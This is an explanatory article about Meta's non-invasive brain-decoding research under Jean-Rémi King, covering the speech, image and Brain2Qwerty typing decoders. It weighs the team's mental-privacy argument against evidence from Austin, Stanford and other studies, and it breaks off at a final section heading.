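# Jean-Rémi King and Meta on mental privacy and the ethics of brain decoding

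## What has Jean-Rémi King's team at Meta decoded from the brain?

Jean-Rémi King is a French neuroscientist who leads a team at Meta working on brain decoding, which means inferring what a person perceives, does or thinks from recordings of their brain activity. The team records from outside the skull, without surgery, and uses AI to interpret the recordings. Since 2022 it has published systems that pick out the speech a volunteer is hearing, reconstruct pictures a volunteer is looking at, and write out sentences a volunteer is typing. King and his colleagues hope such systems will one day help people who cannot speak or move. The same systems raise a question about mental privacy, which is a person's control over whether others can learn the contents of their mind.

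King leads Meta's Brain & AI research team, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* still described him as leading this research. The team works in the Paris office of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons* (Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues, 2026), which King co-authored, lists him at the École Normale Supérieure, also in Paris.

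In *Mindreading with Jean Rémi-King*, an episode of the StarTalk podcast with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, King said that FAIR is structured like an academic lab. He said his team wants to understand how the brain works, and perhaps to use the principles it finds to improve AI algorithms. The team uses AI both to find patterns in noisy data and as a model of the brain, since engineers train AI systems to do things that people do, such as recognising objects.

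### Recording a brain and training a decoder

EEG (electroencephalography) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the brain's electric fields. MEG (magnetoencephalography) uses a helmet of sensors to measure the tiny magnetic fields that neurons produce. Neither detects single cells. As King explained on StarTalk, many neurons in the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, point the same way, so their combined fields are strong enough for sensors outside the head to detect. Both methods are fast, and in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 readings a second with each.

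fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) tracks blood flow, which changes when active neurons consume oxygen. Benchetrit, Banville and King (2023), in *Brain decoding*, put its speed at about one snapshot every two seconds, where MEG can take about 5,000 readings a second. In exchange fMRI gives far more spatial detail, with about 100,000 measured points against some 300 MEG sensors. The slowness matters for language. Several words go by in the time that one fMRI image covers, and d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Decoding Individual Words from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, give this as the reason fMRI cannot precisely decode individual words.

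To train a decoder, researchers collect many stretches of brain recording, each paired with a known event, such as a picture on the screen, a sound in the headphones or a key press. The program predicts the event from the recording, and training adjusts the program to make its predictions more accurate. The researchers then test it on recordings kept out of training. King calls what they are looking for a "linking function" between stimulus and response. Part of this function varies from person to person. Broad features, such as the region that responds to faces, sit in similar places in most people, but King said that finer detail is hard to transfer from one brain to another, and that good picture reconstruction typically takes 20 to 40 hours of scanning per participant.

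This procedure suits perception, because the experimenter chooses what the volunteer sees or hears, and muscle movement, because a keyboard logs every press. Imagination is harder to decode because nobody has an outside record of the apple a volunteer pictures, only the instruction to picture one, and because, King said, the brain signal is weaker relative to the noise. He told Tyson that decoders of imagined pictures can beat chance statistically, but "frankly, it's not very convincing" to look at. However, Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes "mind captioning", an fMRI technique that generates sentences about what a person is seeing or picturing.

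### Speech, words and pictures

The team began by decoding speech that people heard. In *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) pooled four public datasets from 169 volunteers who listened to natural speech. Their program ranked 1,594 candidate speech segments by how well each matched three seconds of MEG. At best, it ranked the correct segment first 44% of the time and in the top ten 72.5% of the time. With EEG, the best result was 19.1% among 2,604 segments.

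Lévy and colleagues later cited this research as reaching up to 41% top-10 accuracy, against a chance level of 0.1%. The 41% is probably mislabeled and is the rate at which the program's first choice was right, because d'Ascoli and colleagues give the top-10 figure as 70%, and a 0.1% chance level fits a single guess among a thousand or so segments. Under either measure, the program was choosing from a list that contained the answer. d'Ascoli and colleagues point out that a method that needs the true speech segments at test time has limited practical use.

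Their own decoder instead predicted individual words, decoding all the words of a sentence together. They reported that this improved accuracy by 50% on average over decoding each word alone. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, the Oxford researchers Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found a flaw in that result. The decoder receives a three-second window starting at each word, so neighbouring windows overlap. The decoder can infer from the overlap how long each word lasted, which is a good clue to the word ("the" is short). When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with an artificial signal that kept the same overlaps, accuracy on the fifty most frequent words was 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.3% from real MEG. When the decoder handled each word's MEG separately, it scored 9.5%, compared with 2% for guessing. The MEG signal therefore contains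 some information about words, but much less than the joint method suggested.

To decode pictures, Benchetrit and colleagues used existing MEG recordings of four people who had looked at more than 22,000 photographs for half a second each. Their program converted each MEG window into the kind of numerical description an image-recognition network produces, then searched for the photograph whose description matched best. Among 200 test images, each from a different category, the right one was in the top five about 70% of the time (chance 2.5%). The volunteers had seen each of these test images 12 times, and the researchers averaged the predictions over the repeats. A harder test used 2,400 images, with 12 from each category, so recognising the category was no longer enough, and the figure fell to about 13% (chance 0.21%). The team also fed the decoded descriptions to an image generator. The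 resulting pictures tended to show the right kind of thing but lose details of form, which the same approach recovered better from fMRI.

### Brain2Qwerty v1: typed sentences

The team moved from decoding what people perceive to decoding what they type with Brain2Qwerty. Lévy and colleagues recruited 35 healthy adults in Spain, all native Spanish speakers and skilled typists. Twenty sessions used EEG and twenty used MEG, and five people did both. In each trial, a sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time. The volunteer kept it in mind for a second and a half while looking at a cross, then typed it on a keyboard with non-magnetic springs. Volunteers could not see the letters they typed or correct mistakes.

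Each person typed for about an hour, on average 0.88 hours with EEG and 0.93 with MEG. Gadget Review wrongly reported about 20 hours per volunteer, probably by mistaking the whole group's total, 17.7 hours of EEG and 21.5 of MEG, for each person's.

The decoder works in three stages. The researchers cut the recording into half-second windows, from 0.2 seconds before each keypress to 0.3 seconds after it. A convolutional network, which scans a signal for recurring local patterns, reduces each window to a list of 2,048 numbers. A transformer, the type of network that chatbots also use, then takes all the windows of one sentence together and revises its estimate of each key in the light of the others. It chooses among 29 classes: the letters, the space, numbers, and everything else. Last comes a small language model that has learned from Spanish Wikipedia which characters tend to follow which.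 For each candidate character c the program adds two scores,

score(c) = log P(c from the transformer) + 5 × (language-model score of c after the preceding characters),

and it keeps the 30 best partial sentences as it goes along. The researchers chose the weight of 5 by trying out different values. They tested on sentences that they had left out of training, and they put similar sentences in the same group so that a near-copy of a test sentence could not slip into the training set.

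One of their examples, a sentence meaning "the benefit outweighs the risks", shows what each stage contributes. The last column gives the number of single-character edits needed to restore the original.

| Stage | Text | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on screen | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS | – |
| Typed by the volunteer | EL BEMEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESFOS | 2 |
| Convolutional network | EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII | 10 |
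| With transformer | EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO | 5 |
| With language model | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS | 0 |

The character error rate is the number of edits divided by the length of the true text. The sentence has 31 characters with spaces, so the rate falls from 32% to 16% to zero. The final text has fewer errors than what the volunteer typed, partly because of the language model and partly because the system was trained to predict the letter the person should have pressed.

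Most sentences were decoded less accurately. In the 2025 preprint, the average character error rate with MEG was 32%, ranging from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst. With EEG it was 67%, and the output was rarely comprehensible. Even one of the best-decoded EEG sentences, about types imposing challenges, became a string of real Spanish words about jealousy and acts. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), a paper by the organisers of a decoding contest, lists the peer-reviewed version as "Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity", published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. The Decoder gives that version's error rates as 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG. Alexander Huth, a computational neuroscientist who has decoded language from fMRI, called the work "a real step in decoding" in Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*.

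The decoder mostly picks up hand movements. When it got a letter wrong, it tended to choose a key close to the right one on the keyboard (the correlation between distance and confusion was 0.73), and its internal representations separated left-hand keys from right-hand keys without any instruction to do so. Before the language model was applied, the error rate was also higher on mistyped characters (65%) than on correctly typed ones (38%). Lévy and colleagues read this last result as a hint that higher-level cognition contributes as well. In *From Thought to Action*, a study of how typists' brains produce sentences, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) found other evidence of language in the recordings, with activity related to syllables, words and context as well as letters. But finding such activity is not the same as decoding a sentence that nobody types, which Brain2Qwerty v1 did not attempt.

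### Brain2Qwerty v2: more data, and no keystroke times

Meta announced the second version on 29 June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used MEG to record nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The sentences were in English, according to *Text Without Typing*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The volunteers heard each sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text.

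The main measure is now word accuracy, the share of words decoded correctly. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 61% on average and 78% for the best participant. Meta also reports that more than half of that participant's sentences had at most one wrong word. The news site The Decoder puts that share at 47%, with 28% of sentences decoded perfectly, so "about half" is a safer description.

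Meta sets the 61% beside 8% for "other non-invasive methods". That comparison flatters the new system. The 8% matches an fMRI study that The Decoder mentions, with word errors of 92 to 94%, and fMRI is the slow method. A closer comparison comes from running different kinds of language correction on the same MEG data, as The Decoder reports:

| Method | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
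| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with v1's type of language model | 43% | 26% |
| Full v2 system | 39% | 31% |

The large language model in v2 adds four points of word accuracy over the older kind but lowers character accuracy, because its training rewards fluent sentences even where the brain signal gives them little support. For the worst participant, "cars are not allowed on this road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs". Someone who saw only the output could not tell that it was wrong. The quality of the encoder matters more than the language model, and it depends on the amount of data. The encoder's character error fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to roughly 25% with all 90, with no sign of levelling off.

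Published accounts disagree on whether v2 needs the time of each keystroke. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reported that it does. The Decoder and i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* reported that v2 removes this requirement, and its design supports them. Madishetty (2026), in *Myovox*, a study of speech decoding from facial muscles, notes that v2's encoder is trained with a method called CTC (connectionist temporal classification). At each moment the network outputs a character or a blank, and training raises the combined probability of every sequence that yields the right text once repeats are merged and blanks removed. The researchers therefore need to supply the sentence but not the time of each letter. Zhang and colleagues also list replacing hand-made event-detection pipelines with deep learning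 as one of their advances. The Next Web seems to have confused the two versions, since it also attributes v1's EEG comparison of 29% against 65% to the new study.

V2 does not need keystroke times, which removes one obstacle to live use, but Meta's wording about real-time operation goes further than the evidence. Meta calls v2 a pipeline "capable of real-time sentence decoding", and the paper's abstract refers to "real-time" MEG recordings. Meta's phrase makes sense as a claim about what the design could allow, but the reported accuracy comes from reconstructing sentences out of recorded typing. Neither Meta's announcement nor the abstract describes a test in which words appeared while a volunteer was still typing, and The Decoder's article on the paper lists real-time operation among the things still missing.

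## Why do King and Meta say this is not mind reading?

King and his colleagues accept that brain decoding raises a question about mental privacy. Their answer has changed little since 2023. They say that recordings from outside the skull show what a person sees, hears or does, but very little of what a person only thinks, and that a person can make the recordings useless by resisting. They conclude that decoding someone's brain activity requires that person's consent, for technical as well as legal reasons.

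### The statements

In their 2023 picture-decoding paper, Benchetrit and colleagues wrote that rapid advances make it necessary to preserve mental privacy. They cited findings from other laboratories that decoders lose much of their accuracy when people imagine something instead of perceiving it, and do far worse when people carry out a disruptive task such as counting backward. They concluded that consent is "not only a legal but also and primarily a technical requirement".

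In January 2025 the team made a narrower claim in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025). They distinguished mental content that an experimenter can trigger and repeat, such as the sight of a picture, from content that arises within the person, such as imagination, recall and reasoning. They wrote that decoding the second kind beats chance only if people actively engage in a controlled task, and that even then the results are "effectively mediocre". They concluded that it will therefore not be possible to decode spontaneous trains of thought from neuroimaging in real time and without consent. They also acknowledged that the obstacles to misuse make it harder to help patients with brain lesions.

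Careil, Benchetrit and King (2025), in *Dynadiff*, a May 2025 paper on reconstructing pictures from fMRI, repeated the 2023 argument almost point for point.

King made the case less formally in an undated StarTalk interview. He said that decoding works in certain cases, typically vision and muscle control, but cannot recover what someone is thinking at a given moment, a train of thought, or a password. He attributed the main limit to the physics of the recording rather than the AI. Even scanners that cost millions of dollars produce extremely noisy signals, and when someone imagines something, the signal is "just not there". An MRI scanner also needs a very strong magnetic field, which rules out a consumer version. He saw no "systemic risk" at present, but added that the technology is still evolving.

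The argument has four steps:

1. Non-invasive decoding works well only for what a person perceives or does.
2. It works poorly for what a person imagines, remembers or reasons.
3. A person can spoil it by turning to another mental task.
4. So nobody can decode a person's brain activity without that person's consent.

Benchetrit and colleagues, and later Careil and colleagues, drew this conclusion about brain decoding in general. Banville and colleagues ruled out only the decoding of spontaneous thoughts in real time without consent. A researcher who decoded a provoked reaction, or decoded a recording the next day, would not contradict them.

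### The Austin experiments

Most of the evidence about resistance comes from one project at the University of Texas at Austin, which Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2023. According to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*, three people each spent at least 16 hours in an fMRI scanner, listening mostly to stories from the podcast *The Moth*. The researchers used an early GPT language model to help match patterns of brain activity to words and ideas. The output was a loose paraphrase. When the speaker in one story said she was twenty-three and did not have her driver's license yet, the decoder produced a garbled sentence about being twenty "without having gotten my license".

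Late in 2021 the researchers tested whether a person could defeat the decoder. Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* reports that participants heard a story through headphones as before, but silently named animals or told themselves a different story. "Both of those rendered it completely unusable," Huth said. The decoder recovered neither the story in the headphones nor the participants' own thoughts.

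The researchers also tested decoders on people whose scans had not been used in training. These decoders "performed barely above chance", according to the study as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Use AI to Decode Words From Brain Scans*. To decode a new person's brain activity, an operator would therefore first have to scan that person for hours while they listened to stories. Doctrow, in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, an article from the US National Institutes of Health, notes that this would take active cooperation. Francisco Pereira, a scientist at the National Institute of Mental Health quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, did not expect anyone to use the method to violate people's privacy.

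These results support King, but they come from very few people, and Huth was one of the three main participants. They also concern stories and fMRI. King's team applies them to pictures and MEG, where it has not tested resistance, since its three papers all reuse existing recordings of willing volunteers. The team cites counting backward as an example of resistance, but the tasks that Huth and Doctrow say defeated the decoder were naming animals and telling another story.

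### Imagined stories, dreams and noise

The Austin study also complicates the claim about imagination. King's team correctly cites it to show that decoding gets worse when people imagine things. But when participants imagined telling a story, with nothing playing in their headphones, the decoder still produced a description that Scientific American calls recognizable, if somewhat hazy. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023) presented this as one of the system's two abilities, alongside decoding stories that people hear. Huth said the two experiments together suggested that the decoder was picking up "the thoughts, like the idea", and not just the sound of words.

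The participants were imagining a story on purpose, so the result still fits the statement by Banville and colleagues that decoding inner content requires a controlled task. The other study they cite for that statement, "Neural decoding of visual imagery during sleep" (2013) by Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues, fits less well because a sleeping person is not actively engaged in any task. Horikawa's group decoded the broad subject matter of dreams, which is far from a train of thought, but their result shows that a scanner can detect traces of some spontaneous content. The "mind captioning" technique also makes it harder to say that decoding stops at perception, since it can describe what people merely picture.

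King attributes the weakness of imagination decoding to noise, and his team's comparisons mostly support him. Banville and colleagues measured how closely the picture features predicted from brain activity correlated with the true ones. The choice of scanner made a large difference. With similar numbers of pictures and a simple linear decoder, the correlation was 0.238 for the strongest type of fMRI scanner, 0.057 for MEG and at most 0.033 for EEG. Deep learning also helped, especially where the signal was worst, multiplying the correlation by 1.9 to 2.4 for EEG, 1.5 for MEG and 1.1 to 1.2 for fMRI. This suggests that physics may be the main limit, as King says, but that AI can recover some of the information obscured by noise.

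Repetition is another way to reduce noise. In *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, King's team reports that averaging several responses to the same word quickly leads to high accuracy. But averaging only works if the same signal recurs, and, as the StarTalk conversation brought out, people do not repeat a thought until the noise averages out. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon decode a passing thought, but it is a weaker protection for reactions that someone else can provoke. The volunteers in the 2023 picture study saw each test picture 12 times, and an interrogator could show a suspect the same face just as often.

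### Electrodes inside the skull

Surgical implants avoid much of the noise. King's team reports an accuracy of 20% on a vocabulary of 50 words, compared with 39.5% for an electrode implanted in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The timing shortcut found by Jayalath and Parker Jones probably inflates the 20% figure.

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University reported an implant that decodes inner speech, the silent speech people use when they read or think in words. Ars Technica's *An inner-speech decoder reveals some mental privacy issues* (2025) explains that most speech implants require patients to physically try to speak, which tires people with severe paralysis. The Stanford team wanted to spare patients this effort, but then had to ask whether the implant would also pick up inner speech that patients did not mean to share.

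*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes a test in which two participants looked at a grid of shapes in two colours and counted the shapes of one kind. Nobody told them to count in words. The researchers used a decoder they had trained on instructed inner speech and restricted its output to numbers. It predicted each number independently, so it could not just continue a sequence. In both participants, the decoded numbers rose as the count went on. The same analysis showed no such trend when participants silently said sentences. A rising trend reveals much less than a transcript of the counting would, but the participants had not meant to communicate any of it. The team then designed what Ars Technica calls a first-of-its-kind "mental privacy" safeguard to keep the device from revealing private thoughts.

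King's argument therefore holds only for recordings made outside the skull. Benchetrit and colleagues state this limit when they present their evidence but omit it when they call consent a technical requirement for "brain decoding".

The Stanford result is also a problem for a proposal by two ethicists of speech decoding. In *Speech Restoration and Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) suggest judging a decoder by whether its signals accompany an intention to communicate. Signals that drive the muscles of speech usually do, so they consider decoding them a modest risk. Signals that carry meaning are active whether or not a person wants to say anything, so decoding them is a greater risk. By this standard, Brain2Qwerty is low-risk, because it mostly picks up hand movements and a person has to type, while the Austin decoder is riskier. But the Stanford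 electrodes were in the motor cortex, which should be safer by the same standard, and they still picked up counting that nobody meant to express.

### Cooperation without consent

Even if every non-invasive decoder needs its subject's cooperation, that does not mean it needs consent. Cooperation means doing what the decoder requires, such as keeping still and attending to a task, and people can do that because they are threatened or because they do not know what the recording is for. Consent means agreeing freely and knowing what the recording is for. The Austin experiments show that a person determined to resist can succeed, but they do not show that a frightened person would dare to try.

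Whether an operator can detect resistance matters because an interrogator who detects it can punish it, and so can force people to cooperate. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* considers people who know their brain is being read and try to prevent it. Small muscle movements can add enough noise to ruin the data, but an operator would normally notice them. Letting the mind wander, or doing the task only some of the time, is harder to detect, though not always impossible.

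On StarTalk, one of the hosts raised the possibility with King that a state that could afford a scanner might use it during an interrogation to take information a prisoner refuses to give. King replied that he suspected states "will not need an MRI" to force a secret out of someone. (The transcript has "passport", probably a mishearing of "password".) He added that if the risk exists, scientists should work out what would lead to it.

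King is right that states have easier ways to coerce people. But in saying so, he gives up the idea that consent protects people under interrogation. A state that can force a prisoner to reveal a password can also force the prisoner to lie still and listen. He also doesn't address the fact that people can lie under duress, so an interrogator might want a scanner because a brain recording might seem to offer a check. Huth took the scenario more seriously, telling Scientific American that forced interrogation was among the first things that frightened him about his own results. He and Tang decided that certain practices should be off limits, including decoding people who are not performing a task and decoding people without their knowledge. Such rules would serve little purpose if the technical obstacles were permanent.

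Decoding what someone is shown requires particularly little from them. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked their participant to look at a small red dot without moving his eyes and press a button to say whether each picture was new or old. The task was meant to hold his attention, and they did not analyse his answers. So the decoder needed a still head, open eyes and some attention, and a person can provide all three without agreeing to any decoding.

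In this case the better protection is that the output is of little use, since an interrogator who shows a prisoner a photograph already knows what is in it. Decoded movements could be more useful. King is right that nobody can extract a password that a person merely knows, but typing one during a recording produces the kind of signal that Brain2Qwerty decodes. Without its language model, which would be little help with a random string, the second version has a character error rate of about 28%. If the errors were independent, it would get an eight-character password entirely right about 7% of the time (0.72 to the eighth power), and anyone in a position to try this could more easily record the keystrokes.

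In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026), the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca questions how much it matters whether brain decoding is called "mind reading." He agrees that decoders only infer the most probable content of a thought and don't extract it directly. But reading someone's diary also takes interpretation, and it is still a violation because the wrong lies in the unauthorized access. Ienca also separates decoding what a person is thinking from using brain data to estimate traits or risks, such as a tendency to depression. King's argument covers only the first, so brain data could still reveal such traits or risks even if a person's thoughts were impossible to decode.

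### How long the limits may last

Decoders no longer always need many hours of training data from each person. King said good picture reconstruction took 20 to 40 hours of scanning per person, and in May 2025 Careil and colleagues wrote that their decoder was not suited to people outside its training set. They called reconstruction from any brain an open challenge. Other researchers had meanwhile reduced the hours by training a decoder on several people and then adjusting it with a small amount of data from someone new. A 2024 program called MindEye2 did this with one hour of fMRI.

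In July 2026 Iyer and colleagues adapted MindEye2 to work while the participant is still in the scanner. They began with data from seven people, added about an hour of data from a new participant, and decoded what he saw on his second visit. The program had to pick the picture he was looking at from 50 candidates, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Analysis | Delay | Correct picture chosen |
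|---|---|---|
| Fast | 14.5 seconds | 36% |
| Slow | 36 seconds | 58% |
| End of run | 2.7 minutes | 66% |
| Offline | 1 day | 76% |

The three quicker results come from simulations of real-time conditions, though the researchers also ran a live session in which reconstructions appeared soon after each picture. The participant was one of the researchers, and so highly cooperative. They repeated their main findings with data from one other person. They also used a common type of scanner, available at tens of thousands of hospitals and universities, while much earlier work used a rarer and stronger one. None of this lets anyone decode a stranger immediately, because the new person still has to provide an hour of data, but an hour is much easier to obtain than 20, whether by persuasion or by force.

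More data also keeps improving the decoders. Banville and colleagues analysed 498 hours of recordings from 84 people and found no plateau. Accuracy followed a curve of the form

accuracy = a + b × log(amount of data),

which means that each doubling of the data adds the same fixed amount. Improvement therefore continues but becomes steadily more expensive. It also depends on recording the same person for longer. When the researchers doubled the number of people in their largest EEG dataset from 24 to 48, the score rose by only 0.004, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, a company could not get far by pooling short recordings from a great many users. It would need long recordings from each one, which again takes cooperation. The curve also describes pictures that people saw, and says nothing about whether imagined content would improve in the same way.

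King's point that the physics keeps these machines in the laboratory may not hold for every method either. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy detects the same blood-flow changes as fMRI by shining light through the skull, and it can fit in a headset. Huth and Tang blurred their fMRI data to imitate the best research headsets, and Huth told Scientific American that the decoded text "doesn't get that much worse". Consumer headsets are far less precise than those, but Huth thinks an affordable one will probably be good enough someday.

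Finally, a person can resist decoding only during the recording. Tang has warned that a brain scan may yield quite different information a year from now than it does today. Someone who cooperated with a scan for one purpose cannot go back and name animals to resist a better decoder run later on the stored data.

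## How close is the research to helping people who cannot communicate?

King gives two medical aims for decoding brain activity without surgery. He wants to restore communication to people who have lost it through a brain lesion, and to find out whether unresponsive patients are conscious. Brain2Qwerty is a step towards the first aim, but both published versions decode the typing of healthy people. Surgical implants already let some paralysed people write with far fewer errors than Brain2Qwerty.

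### The patients King has in mind

On StarTalk, King described people who can think but cannot speak or move their faces because an injury, or a period without oxygen, has damaged the part of the brain that controls movement. Lévy and colleagues add people with severe paralysis or ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A typing decoder depends on the person still being able to form a sentence and knowing how to type it, so it would do little for someone whose brain lesion has damaged their ability to use language.

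The diagnostic aim concerns people who are awake but unresponsive, as sometimes happens after a coma. Doctors want to know whether such a patient is unaware of their surroundings or aware but completely paralysed. King also mentioned that a lesion may have damaged the patient's motivation, so that they could respond but do not. His team also names both aims in *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), which describes non-invasive interfaces as a way to "assist or diagnose" patients with brain lesions.

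Diagnosing consciousness requires much less information than conversation. Doctors can ask a patient to imagine moving a hand, then check whether the brain response follows the instruction. They can repeat the request many times and average out the noise, so a decoder far too inaccurate to decode sentences might still be useful. A failed test proves little, though, because a conscious patient might be asleep, confused or unmotivated. Lévy and colleagues also point out that patients must keep imagining movements for a long time.

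### Why look for an alternative to implants?

Implants can cause brain haemorrhage and infection, and Lévy and colleagues note that they are still hard to keep working for long periods. They conclude that current implants cannot easily serve the many patients who respond poorly or not at all. Surgery is especially hard to justify for an unresponsive patient, because nobody knows beforehand whether the patient could use the device.

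Non-invasive interfaces already exist, mostly using EEG, but they are slow, tiring and only modestly accurate. Users typically have to stare at flickering symbols or imagine moving a limb. Lévy and colleagues cite a public benchmark in which EEG decoders identified which of four kinds of movement a person was imagining 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Brain2Qwerty replaces these exercises with typing, which most people find natural.

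### Brain2Qwerty and the implants

The closest comparison is an implant that also decodes typing on a QWERTY keyboard. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues tested it on two people, who tried to move their fingers as if typing (*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, 2026). One has advanced ALS and the other has a spinal cord injury, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

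| | Brain2Qwerty v2 | Typing implant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Nine healthy volunteers | Two people with paralysis |
| Task | Real typing | Attempted finger movements |
| Training data per person | 10 hours, about 2,400 sentences | As few as 30 sentences |
| Word error rate | 39% on average, 22% for the best participant | 1.6% for one participant at top speed |
| Place | MEG laboratory | The user's home |

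The implant's top speed was 22 words a minute. That is nearly as fast as the average person can text on a smartphone, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon who was not involved in the study, called it "an important technical advance".

The word error rates are not strictly comparable. The 1.6% comes from one person's best performance, so it should be compared with 22%, not 39%. The studies also used different sentences and language models. In their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) interpret each score within the conditions of its experiment and do not pool scores across studies.

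Speed is even harder to compare. The volunteers in the first Brain2Qwerty study typed about 152 characters a minute with their hands, more than the implant user's 110. They could not have communicated that fast through the decoder, because it produced no text until they had finished typing each sentence.

Most of the remaining differences favour Brain2Qwerty, so the gap is larger than it looks. Its volunteers had working hands, and Lévy and colleagues chose good typists. In their study, a simple decoder was most accurate about 40 milliseconds after a key press, and the full system also used signal recorded after the press. Some of that signal may come from feeling the finger move and touch the key. A paralysed person trying to type would not produce that part.

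Implants that decode attempted speech are also well ahead. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2024 study, a man with ALS whose speech was severely slurred reached 99.6% word accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training data. The researchers then expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and he sustained 97.5% accuracy more than eight months after surgery. Yang and colleagues cite 2025 studies that turned attempted speech into a continuous synthetic voice, not just text. The Next Web reports that one speech implant let a man with ALS work full time.

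Meta suggests that more data alone could further narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues write more cautiously that it could "partially" bridge it. In their results, the encoder's character error rate fell by 11 to 12 points with each doubling of the data, to about 25% with all 90 hours. If that trend continued, two more doublings, to about 40 hours per person, would bring the rate close to zero. This rough estimate is optimistic because the rate cannot keep falling by the same amount as it approaches zero. Banville and colleagues estimate that MEG costs about $550 an hour, so 40 hours would cost about $22,000. For a severely ill patient, the time might be a greater obstacle than the money, since 40 hours is far longer than the 30 sentences that were enough for the implant.

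### What stands between the laboratory and a patient

Both Brain2Qwerty studies tested only healthy volunteers. King's team does work with patients, but for other purposes. He told StarTalk about a project with the Rothschild Hospital in Paris to study how children acquire language. Children with epilepsy, some only two years old, listen to audiobooks while electrodes that surgeons have already implanted record their brain activity. The project does not test whether a paralysed adult can type through a scanner.

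Lévy and colleagues suggest that a system like the present one could suit people with degenerative diseases who can still move. These patients could record training data early in the illness, but a decoder trained then might not work after the disease had progressed. The method does not suit locked-in patients, because they cannot type to produce the training data.

Lévy and colleagues propose asking patients who cannot communicate to imagine typing. The second version of Brain2Qwerty makes this more practical because it does not need to know when each key was pressed. A researcher could show a patient a sentence, ask them to imagine typing it, and train the decoder on the recorded brain activity. But nobody could check that the patient had imagined typing the sentence, and imagined actions produce weaker signals than real ones.

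The University of Florida's *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a similar approach using EEG, in which a participant imagines writing letters by hand, for example to spell "help", and a small neural network classifies them. Recognising separate letters is a much more limited task than decoding sentences.

The implant results suggest that it would be better to ask paralysed people to *attempt* to type. The two users in the study by Jude and colleagues did this, and their motor cortex still produced signals clear enough to decode. The study does not show whether sensors outside the skull could pick up the same signals. That has to be tested on paralysed people, because healthy volunteers' fingers move when they attempt to type.

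**Learning from other people.** Lévy and colleagues also suggest building models that generalise from one person to another, so that a patient would need to provide little or no data. The evidence for this approach is mixed. For pictures, Banville and colleagues found that adding more people barely helped. For typing, *Text Without Typing* reports a median word error rate of 66.5% when the researchers trained a decoder on one person's data, and 47.8% when they used their combined method on all nine people. One possible reason for the difference between pictures and typing is that brain signals for finger movements are more alike across people than those for the details of a picture.

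But each of the nine people had contributed ten hours of recordings. The comparison shows that other people's data can improve a decoder for someone whose own recordings were used to train it, but not how well the decoder would work on a new person. Decoding the brain activity of a patient with a brain lesion would be even harder, because the training data would come from undamaged brains.

MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields, which are extremely weak. King explained on StarTalk that moving metal objects nearby produce far stronger fields, so MEG laboratories use magnetically shielded rooms. Lévy and colleagues had to exclude one volunteer's MEG data because of a metallic component, and a patient who depends on a ventilator or a powered wheelchair would bring much more metal. Volunteers also have to keep their heads still inside a rigid helmet, and TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts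 into words typed on a screen* reports that even a slight tilt scrambles the signal.

Lévy and colleagues hope to solve the problem with optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs), which detect magnetic fields by passing laser light through a vapour of atoms. Conventional MEG sensors work only at extremely low temperatures, so their helmets are bulky and fixed in place. OPMs need no such cooling and can sit in a light helmet that moves with the head. The Decoder reports that the second version of Brain2Qwerty worked almost as well with half the usual number of sensors, so a simpler helmet might be enough, although that test used conventional sensors. OPMs would reduce the problem of head movement, but the patient would still need protection from magnetic noise in the room, so a wearable helmet would not by itself make the system usable at home.

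### The obstacles that also protect privacy

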